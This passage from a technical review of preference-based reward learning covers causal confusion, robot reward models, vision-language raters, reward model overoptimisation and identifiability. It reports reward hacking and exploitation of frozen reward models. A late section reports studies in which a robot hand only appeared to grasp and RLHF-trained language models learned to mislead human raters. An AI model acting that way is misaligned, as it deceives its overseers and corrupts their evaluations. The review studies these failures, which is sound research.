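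Shorter segments leave fewer steps to choose from, but they give the rater less information. On most tasks with the Walker robot, Yang and colleagues got similar results from segments of 25 and 200 steps. They suggest that walking is so repetitive that a short segment contains everything relevant. A task with one decisive moment would be a harder test.

### Features that accompany success without causing it

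The same ambiguity affects the features within a single image. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and its arm ends up raised in every successful clip. Let $c$ be 1 if the cup is on the shelf and 0 otherwise. Let $h$ be 3 if the arm is raised, because the arm fills more of the picture, and 0 otherwise. The reward is $w_c c + w_h h$. If every comparison sets a success against a failure, the features always differ by 1 and 3. Each label changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to 3, so weights that start at zero keep that ratio. When the fitted reward for a success is 4 higher than for a failure, $w_c$ is 0.4 and $w_h$ is 1.2. The cup accounts for 0.4 of that gap and the arm for 3.6, so an agent can collect 90% of the reward by raising its arm without the cup.

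This mistake is known as causal confusion. More labels of the same kind don't correct it, and the reward model would predict unseen labels of that kind well. Correcting it requires a pair that separates the features, such as a cup on the shelf with the arm lowered against a raised, empty arm. The training loop may produce such pairs by itself, because raters will see the agent waving its empty arm and rate it lower. Training on fixed recordings doesn't produce new pairs that could correct the mistake.

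In a systematic study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2023) found that reward models that made almost no errors on unseen comparisons still produced poor policies on simulated tasks. The policies drifted into situations that the comparisons had not covered, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low. Irrelevant features, label errors and hidden parts of the state could all make this worse. The problem should be greater with images, because every shadow, camera angle and background object is another feature that might correlate with success by chance.

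### Rewards that depend on what came before

Some preferences don't fit any reward computed from one step at a time. Suppose a robot should water a plant once, and the camera can't show whether the soil is wet. Raters prefer one watering to none, and they also prefer one watering to two. If each watering earns $w$, the first preference requires $w > 0$, but the second requires $w > 2w$, which makes $w$ negative. A reward that takes the past into account can give +1 for the first watering and −1 for the next.

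*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) learns rewards of this kind. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to read a whole segment, and replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted one:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t w^1_t\, r^1_t - \sum_t w^2_t\, r^2_t\Big).$$

The reward $r_t$ depends on everything up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment. A label now adjusts each reward in proportion to its weight. If the step where the agent presses the button has a weight of 0.5 and the other 49 steps have 0.01 each, that step's reward receives about half of the total adjustment instead of a fiftieth.

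However, the weights are learned from the same labels as the rewards, so they don't remove the ambiguity. A reward of 4 with a weight of 0.5 predicts the same choices as a reward of 2 with a weight of 1, and the network could just as well put its weight on the raised arm. The agent trains on $r_t$ alone, because the weights depend on steps that haven't happened yet when it acts.

Kim and colleagues report that their method, using real human comparisons, solved several simulated control tasks on which earlier reward models failed. But many of the tests used the family of fixed recordings described earlier, on which even a wrong reward can produce good returns.

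### Learning features before the labels arrive

A reward model has less to learn from its labels if it starts with a short list of useful features. Unlabelled recordings can supply these features because they show which situations lead to which others. Yang and colleagues, whose human Adroit labels were discussed earlier, build on this idea with a method called FB-PbRL.

In the first stage, two networks learn from recordings that contain no rewards. The backward network turns each state $s$ into a list of numbers $B(s)$. The forward network produces another list, $F(s,a,z)$, where $z$ stands for a task. Training adjusts both so that the product $F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')$ estimates how often an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$, and then pursues task $z$, will visit state $s'$, with distant visits counting for less. If the reward for visiting a state is $B(s')\cdot z$, adding up all the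 expected visits gives a total future reward of

$$Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)\cdot z.$$

Once $z$ is known, the agent can therefore pick the action that maximises this product, without learning the task from scratch.

The comparisons only have to determine $z$, which has a few hundred numbers at most. FB-PbRL summarises each segment by the average $\bar B$ of its states' features and minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\big(z\cdot(\bar B_{\text{preferred}} - \bar B_{\text{other}})\big).$$

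This is the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. If the preferred segment's features average (0.8, 0.1) and the other segment's average (0.2, 0.3), the label moves $z$ in the direction (0.6, −0.2). In the second stage, FB-PbRL searches for $z$ and fine-tunes both networks at the same time, because general features meant for all possible tasks may fit the actual task poorly.

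Yang and colleagues tested the method on 16 simulated tasks, four in each of four settings. For each task, they used 2,000 comparisons from a scripted rater and did five runs. The recordings came from an agent that had explored without a goal. The table gives each setting's average return over its four tasks, with a maximum of 1,000 per task.

| Setting | Best earlier method | Search for $z$ only | Search and fine-tuning |
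|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point moving through a maze | 337 | 69 | 571 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from learning the features in advance. When the researchers fitted an ordinary reward model to the comparisons and then used it to fine-tune the same pretrained networks, the averages on the three robots were 537, 601 and 714, worse than FB-PbRL but better than the earlier methods. Fewer labels were also needed, since cutting the number of comparisons on Quadruped from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance by only about 10%.

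Learning features in advance cannot make up for behaviour missing from the recordings. The maze agent started in the top left corner and seldom reached the bottom right. On the task of going there, FB-PbRL scored 6, while two earlier methods scored 53 and 78. Averaging over a segment also discards the order of its steps, so this reward couldn't express a preference for watering the plant only once. And if the arm is raised in the recordings whenever the cup is on the shelf, the features may not distinguish the two.

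The results with human labels are less impressive. On a simulated button-pressing task with 200 human comparisons, FB-PbRL succeeded 71% of the time and a competing method 70%, with standard deviations of about 9 points. On the two Adroit pen tasks, with 100 comparisons each, it did better on one and worse on the other. All 16 main tasks gave the agent exact positions and speeds instead of images, so they don't test whether the method would pick out the right features from images.

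*FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts from images and uses no comparisons. It trains a world model, a network that predicts what happens next, on recordings without rewards. A second network translates a written instruction or a video into a goal state inside that world model, and a third estimates how many steps separate any two states. The agent receives a separate reward at each step, equal to minus the estimated number of steps to the goal.

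The obvious alternative is to reward states for resembling the goal. Wang and colleagues found that this often led to reward hacking, in which the agent collects reward without doing the task, especially in movement tasks. When the Cheetah robot had to run, the normalised score was 0.81 with a reward based on distance and 0.21 with one based on resemblance, presumably because an agent can resemble a runner without moving forward. Across all the tasks compared, the scores averaged 0.81 and 0.52, although resemblance worked better for turning on a stove burner. These tests also took place entirely in simulation.

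### Reward models pretrained on robot video

A reward model can also start from a network pretrained on images and language. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters on over a million recordings, which cover 21 kinds of robot and include videos of people. The model receives an instruction and eight frames of video. For a successful demonstration, it learns to predict progress. The target for frame $t$ out of $T$ is $t/T$, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. Giving every frame its own target avoids the problem of credit assignment, but it assumes that demonstrations advance at a steady pace. If the robot pauses for a quarter of the recording, the target still rises by 0.25 during the pause.

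Failed attempts have no obvious progress values, because a robot may get halfway through a task and then drop the cup it is carrying. Liang and colleagues instead use them in comparisons, which a program constructs without human raters. The program ranks a successful recording above a failed one of the same task. It ranks a recording that matches the instruction above a recording of a different task. It also plays part of a successful recording backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and ranks the forward version above the reversed one.

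Two of these constructions directly counter causal confusion. A recording and its reversal show the same robot, room and lighting, so none of these can explain the label. Swapping the instruction has a similar effect because the same video is preferred under one instruction and rejected under another. Liang and colleagues also give both videos in a pair the same number of frames so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality. Pairs of successes and failures offer less protection, because if the failures mostly come from different laboratories than the successes, the model could learn to recognise the laboratory. Reversed videos may contain motions that no real failure would produce, such as a block leaping from the floor into the gripper.

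On recordings from six unfamiliar scenes at three institutions, Robometer's rewards ranked attempts 14% more accurately on average than earlier reward models did. They also distinguished successes from weaker attempts better, by a relative 32%. Real robots that learned from its rewards, or from data it had selected, succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best competing method in each kind of test. The developers made these comparisons themselves, but the comparisons involve physical robots, unlike the human-label results of *Preference Transformer* and FB-PbRL.

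*RoboReward* (2026) trains its models to give progress scores from 1 to 5 instead of comparing videos. Its training data include videos paired with the wrong instruction and videos cut off before the task is complete. People checked the labels in its benchmark of real-robot recordings. Its 8-billion-parameter model was the most accurate overall of the 22 models tested, ahead of much larger general-purpose ones. The general-purpose models' accuracy varied widely between robots and scenes. *RoboReward* leaves longer tasks with several stages to future work because credit assignment and progress are harder to judge there, which suggests that large-scale pretraining has not solved credit assignment.

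### Vision-language models as raters

A general-purpose vision-language model can replace the human rater instead of serving as the reward itself. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows such a model two images from the agent's experience, along with a written goal, and asks which image is closer to achieving it. A separate reward model then learns from the answers as it would from a human rater's. Asking for comparisons avoids relying on the vision-language model for absolute scores.

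Li and colleagues adapted this procedure to measure what kind of mistakes such raters make. They first prompt the model to describe both images and how they differ with respect to the goal. They then give the model only that description and prompt it to answer 0, 1, or −1 if it is unsure, so details missing from the description can't inform the label. Pairs labelled −1 are dropped. Because each item is a single image, the label can't be credited to the wrong step, but the model can't see how fast a pole is falling.

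The raters were three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The tasks were CartPole and a simulated robot arm pushing a football into a goal. For comparison, Li and colleagues also trained agents on labels with the same flip rate but uniform noise. A higher return is better on both tasks. The CartPole returns are negative, so the best values are closest to zero.

| Task and rater | Flip rate | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform noise |
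|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7B | 46% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32B | 7% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72B | 1% | −46 | −23 |
| Football, 7B | 46% | 5 | 67 |
| Football, 32B | 36% | 301 | 362 |
| Football, 72B | 30% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model's labels on CartPole were only slightly more accurate than chance, yet the agent learned the task from them. When errors were equally frequent but spread uniformly across the labels, the agent failed completely. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model making most of its errors on pairs of nearly identical images.

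If labels are flipped uniformly at the exact rate of 45.8%, each one carries only $(1-2\times0.458)^2$, or 0.7%, of the information in a correct label, so 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 7 correct ones. If the rater instead guesses on 916 pairs of look-alike images and gets the other 84 right, the flip rate is the same, but the data contain 84 reliable labels about clear differences. The guesses also do little harm, because a label changes the reward model only in proportion to how much the two images differ.

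The larger models' results on CartPole are harder to interpret. Their labels were far more accurate but led to worse returns than labels with uniform noise at the same error rate, possibly because the few remaining errors followed a pattern. The results may also be due to chance, since Li and colleagues ran the 32B and 72B models only once each. For the same reason, the finding that the agent learned faster from the 7B model than from the larger ones needs repeating before anyone builds on it.

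The football results show that single runs are unreliable. With uniform noise, the agent scored 362 at a flip rate of 36% but only 3 at 30%, and the lower flip rate is very unlikely to have caused the lower score. The agent did not solve the task with any of the raters. Some of the raters' errors again fell on similar images, but others came from misreading the scene. In one pair, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view. These flip rates come from one generation of raters on two simulated tasks, and Qwen2.5-VL is no longer the newest model in its family (Robometer builds on its successor).

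### Auditing rewards from imagined futures

A robot can avoid some trial and error by predicting the result of an action before taking it. A world model generates a video of what would happen, and a reward model scores the video. Either model can be wrong, and choosing the action with the highest score favours actions whose scores these errors inflate. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third network, an auditor, that estimates when a high score is undeserved.

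They use it to choose training examples for a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot commands. For each starting situation there is an existing example and four alternatives, each lasting at most eight commands, or 0.4 seconds. The reward model watches the imagined videos and predicts each candidate's quality. During its training, the correct values come from carrying out the same actions in a simulator and applying a formula:

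$$(0.35P + 0.30G + 0.20M + 0.15E)\,(0.35 + 0.65S),$$

where $P$ stands for progress, $G$ for pursuing the right goal, $M$ for handling the object well, $E$ for smooth execution and $S$ for safety, all between 0 and 1. A candidate with values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 and perfect safety gets 0.865. If it hits an obstacle and $S$ falls to 0.2, the formula gives 0.415, and an additional rule for unsafe actions caps the score at 0.339. No rater compares anything here. The designers chose the weights by hand, so the difficulty of writing down a reward, which comparisons were meant to avoid, comes back.

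The auditor learns from cases where the reward model predicted at least 0.58, the simulator gave at most 0.42, and the two differed by at least 0.20. The colliding candidate would be such a case if the reward model scored it 0.60. An alternative replaces the existing example only if its predicted quality is more than 0.15 higher and the auditor's risk estimate is at most 0.50. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded execution of each chosen example, not the imagined one.

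Choosing by predicted reward alone replaced 310 of 384 existing examples, and 219 of the replacements were worse than the originals. Adding the margin and the auditor reduced this to 111 replacements, 59 of them worse. The average true quality of the chosen examples hardly differed between the two rules, because the stricter rule also rejected good candidates. The trained policies did differ in success rate, which averaged 73.25% with the existing examples, 74.78% with the reward model and the margin, and 76.25% with the auditor as well, over 40 simulated tasks and three training runs. The auditor added 1.47 points, with standard deviations of about 0.6 between runs. It helped in all three runs, but on one of the four groups of tasks the full method did a point worse than the existing examples.

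The imagined videos added little. A reward model that saw only the starting image, the instruction and the commands picked the best of the five candidates 30% of the time. It did so 33% of the time with imagined videos and 51% of the time with recordings of what really happened. More accurate imagined videos would therefore probably help more than a better reward model.

Kong and colleagues also tested the selection rule on a real robot arm, using 300 recorded attempts at three tasks, divided into 60 groups of five. Compared with choosing by reward alone, the auditor raised the number of selected attempts that completed the task from 45 to 47, and the number that did so without collisions or other faults from 35 to 42. The test used recorded videos rather than imagined futures, and no policy was trained on the selected attempts. Preparing the method for a real robot would also take a lot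 of work. The reward model and auditor relied on 32,000 pairs of imagined and executed actions, with four different actions from each of 8,000 starting situations. A simulator can restore a situation exactly before each attempt, but with a real robot someone has to put the objects back.

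## What happens when an agent optimises an imperfect reward model

Picking the best-scoring imagined future favours behaviour that the reward model overrates. Training a policy favours such behaviour even more strongly, because the agent tries many behaviours and repeats those that score well. Overoptimisation begins when further training raises the reward model's score while true quality falls.

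### Why a small average error does not protect a policy

Suppose a reward model is right about everything except one behaviour in 100,000, which it overrates by 5 points. On behaviour drawn at random, its average error is 0.00005 points, which barely lowers its agreement with human preferences on held-out data. But a policy optimised against the model can learn to produce the overrated behaviour every time, which raises the average error to 5 points.

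The behaviour the agent finds will often be one that no rater has compared with another, because labels against it would have lowered its score. Larger tasks leave more behaviours uncompared. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a recent theoretical model by Marklund and colleagues in which optimising over a large space of outcomes leads to catastrophic results with high probability.

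Selection inflates scores even when the reward model has no particular weak spot. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the answers' true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is true quality plus an independent normal error of the same size. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the chosen answer has an expected score of about 3.5. Its expected true quality is

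$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)}+\text{Var(error)}} \times \text{score} = \tfrac12 \times 3.5 \approx 1.8.$$

The errors of all 100 answers average about zero, but the chosen answer's error averages 1.8. With 10,000 answers, the chosen answer's expected score rises to 5.4 and its expected true quality to 2.7. The score overstates quality by more than before, but the answers keep getting better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the general form of this equation to show that independent normal error alone can't cause overoptimisation.

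### Errors that make more optimisation harmful

Rare but very large errors can make the chosen answer worse as the batch grows. Suppose the example also includes a phrase that occurs in one answer in 1,000 and raises the score by 20, whatever the answer's quality. A batch of 100 answers has a 10% chance of containing the phrase, and a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance. An answer with the phrase nearly always wins, and if only one answer has it, that answer's expected quality is only average. The chosen answer's expected quality falls from about 1.6 with 100 answers to about 1.0 with 1,000.

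A reward model's error is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. However large an error is, some rarer answer has a larger one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, demanding ever higher scores eventually yields answers no better than average. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

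A reward model can agree with every label it was trained on and still give higher scores to worse answers. Suppose raters have compared answers of 100 to 300 words, and every extra 100 words made an answer better by 1 point. The reward model learns this relationship and extends it to longer answers, but quality actually peaks at 400 words and then falls by 1 point per 100 words. A policy that writes 1,000 words scores 9 points more than one that writes 100, but its answers are 3 points worse. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to this kind of failure outside the training data, and had seen policies write very long answers where people preferred short ones.

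### Exploiting a frozen reward model in Atari

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games using demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, mostly from a scripted rater. They collected new comparisons throughout training, then froze the reward model from each game's best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

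The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing feedback, although a frozen reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model. With continuing feedback, the rater sees clips of such behaviour and can mark them down. Scores still sometimes fell for a while, especially when labels were noisy, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. The comparisons from the first run had presumably corrected the loopholes that its agent found, but not the others that the new agent exploited.

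### The curves for language models

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation in language models without human raters. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and took its scores as the reference reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised against each one and tracked the reference reward.

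They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. The gain in reference reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the growing harm from the reward model's errors. The values differ between the two methods and between reward models. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the gain reaches 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, and then declines. For reinforcement learning the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

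The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results from up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Neither formula is derived from theory, and the one for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so the peak was higher and came later. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave much better results, but training four times on the same comparisons changed nothing. A larger policy started higher and gained less, but it didn't exploit the reward model more. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward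 model.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the reference reward. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### How much optimisation the data can support

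Aouad and colleagues ask how far a policy should move when it has $M$ comparisons to learn from. In their model, the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The best of $n$ such draws lies at most $s\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the mean on average. A KL divergence of $K$ allows about as much selection as choosing among $e^K$ answers, while $M$ comparisons can provide information about at most $2M$ answers. The gain therefore cannot exceed

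$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $s$ and $p$ are both 1, the data limit the gain to 3.9 with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million. A thousand times as many labels thus raises the limit by less than 40%. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the limit stops rising, and further movement mainly risks overoptimisation.

To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They assumed that the peak gain is a constant plus a multiple of a function of $M$. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, $\ln M$ 99.0%, $\sqrt M$ 80% and $M$ itself 57%. These results are clear evidence of slow growth, but they barely distinguish the first two functions. When the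 labels were noisy, with 34% differing from the clean ones, $\ln M$ fitted the smallest model's results slightly better. For the two larger models, tested with clean labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted better.

The peaks are also higher than a developer should expect to reach, because Aouad and colleagues found each one by checking the reference reward, which a developer doesn't have. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and left tests with human labels to future work.

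### Fresh comparisons on the current policy

The Atari results suggest collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of the benefit. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the gain is

$$k \cdot \frac dk\left(\alpha - \beta\ln\frac dk\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d) + \beta d\ln k.$$

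Four rounds instead of one add $1.39\,\beta d$, and another four add only half as much again.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a 410-million-parameter language model. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model judged new answers to 1,000 instructions against each other. After the first round, policies that had moved far from their starting point (a KL divergence above about 200) fell below zero on the reference reward. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the original model each time stayed above zero at that distance. Improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

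The results depended heavily on which comparisons were used to train the reward model and where the policy started in each round. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but took more computation with every round. Using only the latest comparisons, or a sample of fixed size, took less computation but was less effective. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model, partly because their answers had become too uniform. Restarting avoids this but discards what the policy has learned.

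Collecting fresh comparisons also requires raters throughout training, at the prices Lambert gives for human labels. And a robot has to carry out a behaviour the reward model overrates before anyone can rate it lower.

### Penalties for moving away from the starting policy

The KL penalty in the usual language-model objective keeps the policy's answers similar to those that raters compared, and it needs no new labels. However, it limits real improvements as well as exploitation of the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the reference reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore had an effect like stopping training early, though they suspect that other training settings could change this result.

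KL divergence is also a crude measure of how much behaviour has changed. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement. A policy can greatly increase its divergence by rewording answers without changing their quality, and a small, targeted change can have a large effect.

When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get a high average score while staying very close to the starting model in KL divergence. Nearly all its answers stay the same, so true quality doesn't improve. Raising the probability of a rare kind of answer from $q$ to $a$ adds about $a\ln(a/q)$ to the KL divergence. Suppose the starting model produces an answer overrated by at least $t$ points with probability $1/t^2$. Raising that probability to $10/t$ adds about 10 points to the average score. The KL divergence this requires is about 0.09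 for $t = 1{,}000$ and only 0.00016 for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. If the probability instead fell off as $e^{-t}$, the same gain at $t = 1{,}000$ would require a KL divergence of about 10.

Kwa and colleagues proved the general result, and also that a penalty works well when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for extreme inputs also found nothing worth exploiting. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about rare, extreme scores but not about systematic errors, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably depend on quality.

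### Ensembles and pessimistic rewards

A policy can also train on the combined scores of several reward models. Using the lowest score instead of the average avoids answers that only one model rates highly.

Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds by taking either the average or the minimum of their scores. With reward models of 70 million parameters, the average did not significantly improve on the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, both the average and the minimum did much better and came close to the results from pooling all comparisons. Every model has to score every answer, so running four models takes four times as much computation as running one. Averaging the models' parameters into a single network avoids the extra computation, but it gave no clear advantage over the latest model. Like TREND's three reward models, an ensemble also misses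 errors that all its members share.

Taking the minimum is a simple form of pessimism, which means judging behaviour by the least favourable plausible reward. Zhu and colleagues' cautious policy is also pessimistic in this sense. But a pessimistic agent also avoids unfamiliar behaviour that happens to be good.

### Treating corruption, overoptimisation and verbosity together

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, add three terms to DPO. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, their method, DPO-COV, minimises

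$$-\ln\sigma\big(m + \omega(|y_w|-|y_l|) + \delta\big) + \lambda\delta - \beta\eta\ln\pi(y_w|x).$$

Here $m$ is the bracket in the ordinary DPO loss and $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens.

The adjustment $\delta \ge 0$ deals with corrupted labels as in R³M, taking effect only when the recorded choice has a probability below $1-\lambda$.

The $\omega$ term counters verbosity by attributing part of the rater's choice to length, so the policy can fit the labels without favouring long answers. Suppose two answers have the same learned reward, but one is 200 tokens longer. With $\omega = 0.0005$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of the longer answer against the shorter one are $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, times what they were in the starting model.

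The last term deals with overoptimisation. With a separate reward model, the learner looks for a reward that fits the labels while giving the best policy as small an advantage as possible over the answers in the data, which lowers the reward of unfamiliar answers. In DPO, the term becomes a bonus for keeping the preferred answers probable. If the learner can collect new comparisons, the term's sign flips and the policy seeks out unfamiliar answers, much as Ni and Lai's agent does.

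Chen and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall from the best possible one is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$\frac{(G^2+1)(3+e^R)}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{C + \ln(\text{number of candidate rewards})}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $G$ measures coverage, $R$ is the range of the rewards and $C$ is the total size of the corruptions. The shortfall is measured after subtracting the penalties for length and KL divergence. If $C$ grows no faster than $\ln N$, the bound shrinks almost as fast as with clean data. If a fixed share of labels is corrupt, $C$ grows with $N$ and the bound stops shrinking, as with the guarantees against chosen flips. The bound also grows exponentially with $R$, as Zhu and colleagues' bound does.

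The proof gives little support to the adjustment for corrupted labels. It requires $\lambda$ to be at least $\sigma(R)$. But with rewards between 0 and $R$, the model cannot give a recorded choice a probability below $1-\sigma(R)$, so every $\delta$ is zero. The theorem therefore shows that the method tolerates limited corruption without the adjustment.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a public data set of about 7,000 comparisons and measured how often its answers beat those of a GPT-4 model, after correcting for length.

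| Method | $\lambda$ | $\eta$ | $\omega$ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.7 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 7.61% |
| Length term only | 1 | 0 | 0.0005 | 7.30% |
| Label adjustment only | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 7.04% |
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.29% |
| Pessimism only | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 5.50% |
| Starting model | – | – | – | 4.92% |

The full method came first, but its lead of 0.31 points over the length term alone could easily be due to chance. Pessimism alone did worse than ordinary DPO, and the full method used a tenth as much pessimism. The table is therefore stronger evidence for correcting for length and corrupted labels than for pessimism.

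### Policies that learn to mislead their raters

New comparisons correct a reward model only if raters recognise that the agent's behaviour is bad. In an early OpenAI experiment, a robot hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Showing raters more clips from the same camera would have produced more labels favouring this behaviour.

Raters can accept a larger share of wrong answers without any change in how they judge. Suppose they accept 90% of correct answers, 20% of clumsy wrong answers and 70% of polished wrong ones. A chatbot at first gives 50% correct answers, 40% clumsy wrong ones and 10% polished wrong ones, so raters accept 60% of its answers. If training makes every clumsy answer polished but still wrong, they accept 80%. The chatbot is still right only half the time, but the share of wrong answers that raters accept has risen from 30% to 70%. A reward model trained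 on the new labels will reward polish even more.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave human participants three to ten minutes to judge whether answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct, then compared their verdicts with known solutions. After RLHF, the language models were better at convincing participants but no better at the tasks. The rate at which participants accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems, although nobody had trained the models to deceive. The time limit probably made the effect larger, but paid raters often work quickly too.

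Raters can also mislead an agent by trying to help it. In the Atari experiments with human labels, raters preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Some agents got stuck repeating the approved movements instead of exploring further, even though raters kept providing new labels. Agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than those trained on scripted labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and did better only in BeamRider.

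The simulations by Gao, Wolf and Aouad and their colleagues can't reproduce any of this, because their rater is also their reference reward. An answer the rater scores highly therefore counts as good by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the gap between people's labels and what people want. To measure this gap, someone has to check the answers with information or time that the raters didn't have, as Wen and colleagues did with known solutions.

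## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about a reward

Outside a simulation there is no reference reward, so developers usually judge a reward model by more comparisons of the kind that trained it. But different rewards can produce exactly the same comparisons, and then no number of labels can distinguish them. Raters also make mistakes on the test comparisons, so the reward model that agrees with them most often is not always the most accurate.

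### Rewards that fit the same labels

A reward is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it, or at least narrow the candidates to rewards with the same best policies. Comparisons of equally long segments do not make a reward identifiable, because adding the same constant to the reward for every step changes both segments' total rewards equally.

Suppose an agent in a game can either quit, which takes one step with a reward of 0 and ends the episode, or play on for ten steps with a reward of 0.5 each. Playing on is better, by 5 to 0. If we subtract 1 from the reward for every step, quitting is worth −1 and playing on is worth −5, so the agent quits. A rater who compares one step of play with the step of quitting would choose play 62% of the time under either reward, because the gap is 0.5 in both cases.

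Knox and colleagues give the opposite example, in which an agent loses a point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for each step changes the −1 to +1 and leaves all the comparisons unchanged, but the best policy is then to avoid the goal. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to zero mean, which makes the added constant depend on which behaviour is in the data. This did not affect the best policy in their tasks because they had removed all episodes of variable length, and when every episode lasts equally long, a constant changes every policy's total by the same amount.

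Where episodes can end early, Knox and colleagues suggest fixing the reward after the end at zero and showing raters some clips that include the end. In the game, a two-step clip in which the agent quits and nothing follows is worth 0 under the true reward, and two steps of play are worth 1. Under the shifted reward, both clips are worth −1, so the labels can distinguish the two rewards. In grid worlds, learning from summed reward did far worse without such clips, whether the labels were scripted or human. The remedy assumes that raters see the time after the end as worth nothing, which may be wrong if finishing early frees a robot for other work. The remedy would be unnecessary if raters judged by regret, because the constant changes which option is best and therefore which one has regret.

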